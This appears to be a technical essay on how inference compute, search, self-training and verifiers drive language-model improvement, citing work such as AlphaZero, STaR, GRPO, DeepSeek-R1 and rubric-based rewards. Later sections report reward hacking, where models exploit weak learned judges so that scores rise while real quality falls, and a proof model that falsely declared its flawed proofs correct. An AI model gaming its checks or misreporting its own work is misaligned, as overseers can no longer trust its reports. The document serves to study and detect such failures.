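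Recent measurements cover much larger budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Each attempt could use millions of tokens, and the model could submit new answers repeatedly. AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarizes this and related work, and its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers simulated attacks on computer networks. The table adds results from Moalla and colleagues and from *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), in which a model with 30 billion weights wrote, verified and refined proofs in rounds.

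| Task | Increase in computation | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced olympiad-style proofs | 1 round to 5 | Score rose from 40.7 to 53.4 | *Nemotron-Cascade 2* |
| 100 formalized conjectures with known solutions | Cap of $25 a problem to $150 | Problems solved rose from 66 to 73 | Moalla and colleagues |
| Software engineering | 1 million tokens to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% | AISI |
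| Simulated network attacks | 10 million tokens to 100 million | Gains of up to 59%, with no plateau | AISI |
| Health questions | Beyond the usual budget | No further gain | AISI |

On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14 hours.

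Some of these gains depend on feedback that a user may not have. In one condition, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each submission was correct and stopped at the first success, so the score reflects what the model could reach with a perfect way of choosing among its answers. An attacker on a real network would usually know whether the attack had worked, but someone with a hard exam question would not know whether an answer was correct. Humanity's Last Exam was among the tasks where this feedback mattered most. Scores on the health questions leveled off early even with feedback. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

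Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns from using more tokens in every half-year of releases, but on most benchmarks newer models could use more tokens before their scores peaked. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

### Training on a single problem

All the methods so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* that this limits search on problems that need a new idea, because the model can see its earlier attempts but cannot learn from them in any lasting way. Their method, TTT-Discover, continues to train the model on the one problem it is trying to solve.

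The experiments used a variant of reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model wrote 512 solutions in each of 50 training steps, or 25,600 in total, which cost about $500 per problem. A program scored each solution, for example by how fast its code ran.

First, new attempts start from good earlier ones. A rule adapted from AlphaZero's tree search picks the starting points. It favors solutions that scored well or led to high scores, and adds a bonus for those the model has rarely built on.

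Second, training rewards the best result more than the average one. Instead of the expected reward E[R], it maximizes

log E[e^(βR)]

where a larger β puts more weight on the highest rewards. Suppose a safe approach always earns 0.5, while a risky one earns 1 in a tenth of attempts and 0 otherwise. The safe approach has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.1. With β = 10, it scores 5 on the new measure and the risky one scores 7.7, so training favors the risky one. This suits a search for a record, where one success is enough and the failures cost only computation.

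| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | 25,600 independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (upper bound, lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (lower bound, higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix routine on an H100 chip (microseconds, lower is better) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
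| Programming contest on geometry (score, higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

These are results in sense (c), new but checkable by people. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they tried. The method did not beat the earlier AI result on the second inequality or the top human entry on another chip routine, and it only matched the best known packings of circles in a square. On the Erdős problem, independent attempts by the unchanged model also broke the previous record, so training was not essential to a discovery there.

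Further runs on the matrix routine tested the effects of training and of reusing earlier solutions separately. Independent attempts with fixed weights produced a routine that ran in 5,352 microseconds. Training without reusing solutions reached 5,274, hardly any better. Reusing solutions without training reached 2,061, and the full method reached 1,203. Most of the improvement therefore came from reusing solutions, but that alone would not have beaten the best human routine.

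TTT-Discover so far needs a score that varies by degrees. A program's speed can show whether the model is making progress, but a proof marked only as failed can't. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, addressed this problem by generating easier problems related to each hard one and training on those first.

### What is left after the session

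Search does not change the model's weights, so the next time someone poses the 2% problem, the model's chance of solving it is still 2% per attempt. Within a session, the model can use the notes and failed attempts in its context, as the Lean loop does with its summaries. A later session can use them only if someone saves the text and supplies it again.

Training on a single problem changes the model's weights, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the trained model to find one solution and don't aim to improve it on other problems. They keep only the solution, such as a faster routine or a tighter bound. The skill of finding such solutions carries over to other problems only if it is trained into the weights of a model that people keep using.

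Developers can build the improvement into a model by training it on the good traces, which are becoming much cheaper to produce. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is that the cost of reaching a given score on one composite index of benchmarks has been falling 73-fold a year.

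## Training a model on its own best reasoning

If a model gives better answers after a search, developers can train it to give those answers without searching. Its first guess improves, and the next search starts from that better guess. This cycle has worked best in board games, where a program can try out any legal move and the rules determine who has won.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, began with random play and learned only from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how a single neural network guides the program's tree search with a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end.

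Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of earlier visits to it. A move with a high probability gets visits early, but its bonus U shrinks with each visit. The search keeps choosing it only if it leads to positions with high values.

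The visit counts then serve as a revised opinion about the moves. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B 10%, but A loses several stones a few moves later. The search might end with 200 visits to A, 1,200 to B and 200 to everything else. The revised probabilities are 12.5% for A and 75% for B, and the network learns to predict these figures from the position alone. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

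(z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here v is the network's value, z is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), p_a is the network's probability for move a and π_a is the revised one. The first term pulls the value toward real results, and the second pulls the first guess toward the searched choice. The updated network then plays the next games.

The real results of games matter a great deal because the network's values are noise at the start. A search based on those values gets useful information only from the few lines that reach the end of a game. Finished games provide information about who wins, and the search spreads it to earlier and earlier positions.

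After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. This network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Master used the same basic algorithm, plus human games and hand-designed features.

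DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict expert human moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours. This result supports Silver and Sutton's claim that imitation leaves a model near human level, at least in Go.

Ratings from a tournament at five seconds a move show how much of the search the network had absorbed:

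| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Without search, the network's first guess played nearly as well as AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 graphics processors, but adding search raised its rating by 2,130 points. By the rating formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

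Some of what AlphaGo Zero learned was new to people. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later it more often played variations they had not known. Quanta Magazine (2017) described these as strategies that players had missed over thousands of years. These strategies are beyond human level in sense (c), because people can check them by playing them out. The program also learned in a different order from people. It learned ladders, a capturing pattern that beginners meet early, only late in training.

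*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, to three games, using nearly identical settings for each.

| Game | Training time needed to overtake an earlier champion program | Result of 100 games after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
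| Shogi (Japanese chess) | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

The short training times depended on a lot of hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialized chips to play the games and only 64, of a newer generation, to train the networks on them, so most of the chips were used to produce data. When playing chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and relied on its network to choose which ones to examine.

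### Iterated distillation and amplification

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the general pattern the name iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means getting better answers from the current model M_n by using it more heavily, for instance by searching or by splitting a question among many copies. Distillation means training the next model to give those answers directly:

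M_{n+1} = Distill(Amplify(M_n))

Christiano proposed this cycle of amplification and distillation as a way to build capable AI that stays under human control, with a person directing copies of the model, but it also describes AlphaGo Zero's training. The model improves as long as amplification adds more ability than distillation loses. Progress can therefore stall if the extra computation stops producing better answers, or if the model fails to learn to give those answers without it.

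With language models, amplification is the harder part. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek tried a version of AlphaZero's tree search while developing R1 and gave it up. Because text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess position, DeepSeek capped the number of branches, but the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a second model to judge unfinished reasoning, and that model was hard to train well. DeepSeek concluded that such a search can improve answers at inference time, but that using a model's own search to improve it repeatedly remains a major challenge.

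The methods that have worked so far are cruder. The model writes complete attempts, and a check on the final answer replaces the search.

### STaR: keep the correct attempts

An early version for language models comes from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The method repeats four steps:

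1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. A program discards every attempt with a wrong answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it sees the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads there.
4. The developers fine-tune the original model on all the reasoning that reached a correct answer, with the hints removed, and use the result for the next round.

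The third step addresses the basic loop's failure to teach the model anything from questions it cannot yet answer. On addition problems without hints, the model made little progress on sums of a given length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. With hints, it could learn several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of all sums right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning.

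| Test | GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt | GPT-J trained to answer directly | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (five choices) | 36.6% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| Grade-school word problems | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

The 72.5% score nearly matched that of a directly trained model about 30 times as large. Hints helped little on the word problems, adding reasoning for only another 0.5% of the training questions. Presumably a bare number gives the model much less to work backward from than a phrase such as "grocery cart".

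The filter also lets bad reasoning through. A random guess among five choices is right 20% of the time, and some of the accepted reasoning was just the question restated, followed by a claim that the answer fit. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at higher temperatures to collect more correct answers, more of those answers came from faulty reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. The loop also works only if the model already does better than chance. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not improve this way even on addition.

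Another drawback of STaR, according to *EpiCaR* (2026), is that it puts accuracy first and often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. This is not surprising, since the model trains only on attempts that succeeded.

STaR builds on expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017. In that method, a slow "expert", such as a tree search, improves on the moves of a fast "apprentice" network. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert, and the improved apprentice then makes the expert stronger. AlphaGo Zero has the same structure. In STaR, however, the expert is only an answer key, which shows which attempts succeeded but does not improve as the model does.

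### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

STaR trains only on correct attempts and weights them equally. RLVR also trains on wrong attempts, making them less likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the version DeepSeek used, an attempt's weight is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The weights in a group of attempts always add up to zero. Training raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts and lowers it for every token in the six wrong ones.

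| Correct attempts out of 8 | Weight of each correct attempt | Weight of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A success or failure has a large effect on training when it is rare among the model's answers to a problem. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns little from them. Training therefore depends on problems that the model solves only some of the time.

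Two safeguards keep the updates small. The first limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective. With a limit of 20%, for example, making a token in a good attempt more likely brings no further improvement once its probability has risen by 20%. The second penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

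GRPO has no counterpart to AlphaGo Zero's value estimate. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later retract what it has written so far. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory and computation of a second network. But every token in an attempt gets the same weight, so a mistake that the model later corrects is reinforced along with the correction.

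### DeepSeek-R1-Zero as a test case

R1-Zero is the best-known published test of this method. Training raised its score on the AIME 2024 exam from 15.6% to 77.9%, a much larger gain than selection alone achieves with an ordinary model. GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored 9.3% on the same exam, and voting among 64 attempts raised its score only to 13.4%. R1-Zero's gain built up over thousands of updates, each starting from a slightly better model.

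Part of the gain came from longer reasoning. The model's accuracy and the length of its traces both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. During training, the model also suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when rechecking its work.

The size of the starting model mattered too. In DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights did not improve meaningfully on the AIME, and their answers grew longer but repetitive. Only models with 32 billion weights or more improved substantially. GPT-2 failed similarly in STaR, since a model that almost never succeeds gives the method almost nothing to reinforce.

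R1-Zero's scores are now dated, but its training approach is still in use. In a 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues describe GRPO as widely used for training reasoning models. They find that RLVR substantially improves reasoning in mathematics and code, but that a lack of reliable rewards still makes it hard to extend to open-ended questions and long tasks with many actions. DeepSeek had a practical version of this problem in software engineering, where it did little reinforcement learning because each check took so long.

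### Does each model train the next?

In January 2025 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen conjectured that a model like OpenAI's o1 existed largely to produce training data for its successor, o3. When o1 reached a right answer after a long search, OpenAI could remove the dead ends and train the next model on what remained. If so, a laboratory might gain more by using its strongest model to produce training data than by selling access to it, and customers would mostly get smaller models distilled from it. Gwern was guessing at what OpenAI's staff believed, and acknowledged that the method might give only a one-time boost to test scores.

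OpenAI has not published enough about o3's training data to show whether it learned from its predecessor. DeepSeek's account of R1 is the closest available check, because R1 did learn from its predecessor, R1-Zero. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek sampled its reasoning traces on thousands of problems and kept the readable ones with correct answers. People and another model then rewrote them in a more natural style. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on the rewritten traces and trained it further with reinforcement learning. That model then wrote about 600,000 correct solutions for the next stage of training.

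| Stage | Main training step | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning from the base model | 77.9% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on rewritten traces | 59.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on Dev2's correct solutions and 200,000 other samples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 64.6% |
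| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The step from Dev2 to Dev3 most closely matches what Gwern described, and it added 4.1, 0.5 and 1.1 percentage points. Even these gains may be partly due to the other samples. From R1-Zero to R1, the programming score rose a lot, the AIME score barely moved and the science score fell. Saved traces seem to have helped mainly to make the reasoning readable and to combine it with other skills.

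The big improvement in mathematics came earlier, during R1-Zero's own training run. There the model also produced the data for its next version, but each step's attempts were used within that same run. So Gwern was right about the mechanism, at least in DeepSeek's case. There is much less support for the stronger claim that a finished model is valuable mainly because its traces can train its successor.

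R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam with a single attempt and 86.7% with a vote, and its pass@64 was 90.0%. These scores are close together, so another round of selection on similar problems could teach it little, and continued progress depends on a supply of harder ones.

The prediction about smaller models has held up better. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that developers may use distillation to make smaller, more efficient versions of their flagship models. The think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller models that anyone can download. Neither source says how often laboratories withhold the larger model altogether.

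### Bootstrapping and borrowing

People use the word "distillation" both for making a small model from a large one and for the cycle in AlphaGo Zero. In ordinary distillation, a stronger model writes the training data. Bootstrapping, as in AlphaGo Zero, works even if no stronger model exists, because extra computation and a check make the training data better than the model's usual output.

DeepSeek tried both methods on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0% on AIME 2024, while fine-tuning it on the 800,000 samples DeepSeek had prepared for R1 brought it to 72.6%. For a small model, copying a good teacher took less compute and worked better. But the student still scored below R1's 79.8%, and the teacher had to be trained first. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still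 take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a model has learned from its own reasoning or from other models, because developers so often train on the outputs of one another's models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a newsletter post by a developer of the Olmo models, calls this practice, known as distillation, an industry standard. It reports that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open models, and that Olmo learned from a mixture of open and closed ones. An improvement in such a model may be due more to the models it learned from than to its ability to teach itself.

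Some of the borrowing is unauthorized. In US Senate testimony, policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. OpenAI has also told Congress that DeepSeek used disguised methods to copy American models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

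These accusations make it fair to ask whether R1-Zero's gains were copied from other models, especially as its base model was trained on web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. The accusations do not show that the gains were copied, however. DeepSeek addressed the question with an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before o1 or any other reasoning model was available to copy. The standard version of that model scored 7.9% on AIME 2024 and 4.6% on the 2025 exam. A version trained with about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 22.3% and 18.1%. The gain is much smaller than R1-Zero's, but it is unlikely to have come from copied reasoning traces.

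## How the system knows that its reasoning is right

A model that trains on its own reasoning needs a verifier to determine which reasoning to keep. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that systems improve themselves most where the verifier is most reliable. It describes this as an observed pattern, not a measured law. The table lists the main kinds of verifier, starting with those that depend least on the model they check.

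| Verifier | What a pass establishes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement is true | The formal statement differs from what people meant |
| Running a program | The program passes these tests | The tests miss a case |
| Reference answer | The final answer matches one known to be right | The steps are wrong, or a right answer has an unexpected form |
| Outcome in an environment | An action had a measurable result | The measure leaves out something people wanted |
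| Trained judge or rubric | Another model thinks the answer meets a standard | The judge makes mistakes that training can exploit |
| The model's own vote or confidence | The model's answers agree | The model is consistently wrong |

### Checks that rest on outside evidence

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so persuasive writing makes no difference. The weak point is the translation of the theorem into formal language. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal version has "odd numbers" in place of "primes". The checker will accept an easy proof of the wrong theorem. Yang and colleagues add that a proof is not necessarily wrong if the checker runs out of time.

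One partial defense against incomplete program tests is to hide some of them from the model. Yang and colleagues describe a method called RLEF, in which the model sees the results of public tests while it works, but its reward depends on private ones.

When answers are checked against a reference, a simple matching program may reject a correct answer because its form is unfamiliar, while a model that matches more flexibly may accept wrong answers. Accepting wrong answers generally does more harm, according to the studies that Yang and colleagues review. Rejecting correct answers mostly slows learning, but if the verifier accepts some recognizable kind of wrong answer, the model being trained can learn to produce that kind.

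The rules of a game determine the winner, but outcomes in other environments often need interpretation. ZeroGUI, a system that trains models to operate computer applications, has a second model look at screenshots to decide whether the task is done. The second model doesn't see the first model's claim to have succeeded, and ZeroGUI gives a reward only if repeated judgments all find the task complete.

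### The generation–verification gap

Without outside evidence, a model can improve itself only if it judges answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the generation–verification gap and define it as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

Here J(f) is the average score of the answers that model f writes, u_g is the rating that verifier g gives each answer, and w turns the rating into a weight. In the simplest case, answers that the verifier accepts get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. The gap is then the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

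Song and colleagues had models from 2023 and 2024 write 128 answers to each question and rate every answer once. Qwen2-72B, with 72 billion weights, got small sudoku puzzles right 8.8% of the time, and filtering its answers by its own ratings raised this by 17 percentage points. The version with 7 billion weights gained nothing, presumably because it could not check a filled-in sudoku, even though the check is easy in principle. On trivia questions, the gain was below one percentage point for every Qwen2 model, including one that answered 41% correctly. A model that never learned a fact is unlikely to recognize it among its own guesses.

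The gap also shrinks as a model trains on the answers it accepts. On grade-school word problems, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of training, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. Over these rounds, the models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models rejected some rare correct answers, and that training then made those answers less likely.

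### What a small error rate does

A verifier can be right 95% of the time and still produce bad training data. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts are correct, and the verifier passes 95% of the correct attempts and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are correct and 950 are wrong. The verifier passes 47.5 of each on average, so half of what it passes is wrong.

| Share of attempts that are correct | Share of accepted attempts that are correct |
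|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 16% |

The same verifier therefore gives worse data on harder problems, which are the ones a strong model can still learn from. In the 5% case, a second check would raise the share of correct attempts from 50% to 95% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. But a model that checks the same attempt twice will often make the same mistake both times.

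Choosing the highest-rated attempt can make results worse, because it favors attempts that the verifier overrates. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) demonstrates this with short arithmetic programs. Each task had a hidden target program, and a candidate's true score was the share of eight examples on which its output matched the target's. One verifier ran the candidates, while the other had learned from 1,000 labeled programs per task to rate candidates by superficial features, such as which operations they contained.

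With one candidate per task, the average true score was 0.08. Running 2,048 candidates and picking the best raised it to 0.83. When the learned verifier picked, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, although the verifier's ratings of its picks kept rising. In a larger set of programs, the true score leveled off instead of falling. Reddy M and Karmakar also used a learned verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. Its ratings rose while the true score fell by 90%. When they kept updating the verifier with real results for 10% of the programs, the true score ended six times as high.

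This is reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It doesn't require any intent to deceive. When Reddy M and Karmakar prompted a language model to write programs that would fool a judge, the judge's ratings did not rise. Selecting from honest attempts was enough to produce large differences between the ratings and real results.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

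Rewarding the final answer can reinforce an invalid step, as in the solution that gave 9 × 5 as 50 and still reached the correct answer. Longer solutions have more places where two mistakes can cancel out or a guess can turn out to be right.

The written reasoning may also have little to do with the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, from April 2026, examined this by training a model with 3 billion weights on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem, with rewards for the final answer only. It used two measures:

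- Causal importance: the researchers cut the reasoning short at each point, made the model answer, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If the two hardly differ, the model had settled on the answer before it wrote the reasoning.
- Sufficiency: a second model read the reasoning with the answer removed. The reasoning counts as sufficient if this model gives the same answer whether or not it also sees the question.

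Training lowered the causal importance of the model's reasoning on 19 of the 40 tasks and its sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well as one trained to reason. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, presumably because those tasks required reasoning.

Neither measure tests whether the logic is valid. A trace could determine the model's answer, lead another reader to the same answer and still contain a false step. But the experiment does show that better answers are not evidence of better reasoning. Training on a few good traces beforehand improved both measures. Rewarding the two properties directly also improved them, without reducing accuracy.

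### A trained verifier for written proofs

A proof in ordinary language has no final answer to compare with a known one, so checking it means reading the argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model, called the verifier, to do this. The company collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 if a proof was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. DeepSeek then trained the verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score, with a reward of 1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

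The verifier could earn this reward by predicting the right score for a bad proof while inventing the faults. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Using its ratings as part of the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the fault reports from 0.85 to 0.96. Those figures are the meta-verifier's own ratings, so they may overstate the improvement.

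The next step was to train a model to write proofs, with the verifier supplying the reward. At first this model tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors in them. DeepSeek had it assess each proof as well, and set the reward for a properly formatted response at

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gave itself and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. A worthless proof that the model calls perfect earns 0. The same proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24, and a perfect proof recognized as such earns 1. The best strategy is to find the faults and repair them before submitting.

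As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. DeepSeek automated the labeling by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier vote on whether each reported fault was real. This works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it. A proof received a low score if enough faults were confirmed and a perfect score if none were. DeepSeek sent the remaining proofs to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely.

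The strongest evidence comes from human experts, who graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human competitor scored 90. To do this, it kept a pool of candidate proofs for each problem, ran 64 checks on each proof and revised them for up to 16 rounds. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs. So a trained verifier can be reliable enough to drive improvement on contest problems, at least when it starts from expert grades and gets a lot of computation.

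### Rubrics and model judges

Proofs have one overriding standard, but medical advice, for example, has to be accurate, complete, relevant and safe. A common approach is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular question, and have a language model judge which ones a response meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used 7 to 20 criteria per question. In one version of their method, the reward is

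r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With one of each, a response that missed only the important criterion would earn 1.3/2 = 0.65. Showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10 worked slightly better.

Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards for training a 7-billion-weight model on health questions. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians.

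| Basis of the judge's rating | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Models can write useful rubrics, but they do it better with a good answer to work from. The size of the gains is less certain, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the main tests, so the models may have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. Multiple-choice science questions don't have that problem, and there the rubric method's advantage over unguided ratings was much smaller, at most 7% of the score.

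Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this concern by training with one judge and evaluating with a panel of three leading models from different companies. Each panel member agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, scoring 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure of agreement. At regular intervals during training, Mahmoud and colleagues counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit but all three panel members rejected.

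| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

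A judge that looks fairly accurate before training can become much less reliable during it. The most common error was giving credit to a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. With the weak judge, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the strong judge it was still rising when training ended.

Even a strong judge can favor worse responses if the rubric is bad. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which judges with the rubric chose the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it chose the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including particular content, and the trained model wrote longer responses with more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues found that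 the responses became less factually correct and less relevant.

Developers can watch for this kind of drift. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes tracking the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's, because a constant bias in either judge would not make the gap grow. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give the judge known biases so that they can see when a model begins to exploit them.

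Rubrics are also useful for problems with checkable answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalize invalid steps even when the final answer is right.

### Models that reward themselves

In a self-rewarding system, one model both writes the answers and judges them. It may rate its responses and train on the difference between the best and the worst. For problems with short answers, a simpler method is a vote, in which the model answers each question many times and every attempt that gives the most common answer earns a reward.

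Voting can work surprisingly well for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with 7 billion weights on three sets of problems. On two of them, voting led to about the same peak accuracy as training with the true answers. On the third and hardest, voting kept pace with the true answers for 400 to 600 steps and reached three-quarters of the accuracy they eventually gave, but then accuracy collapsed.

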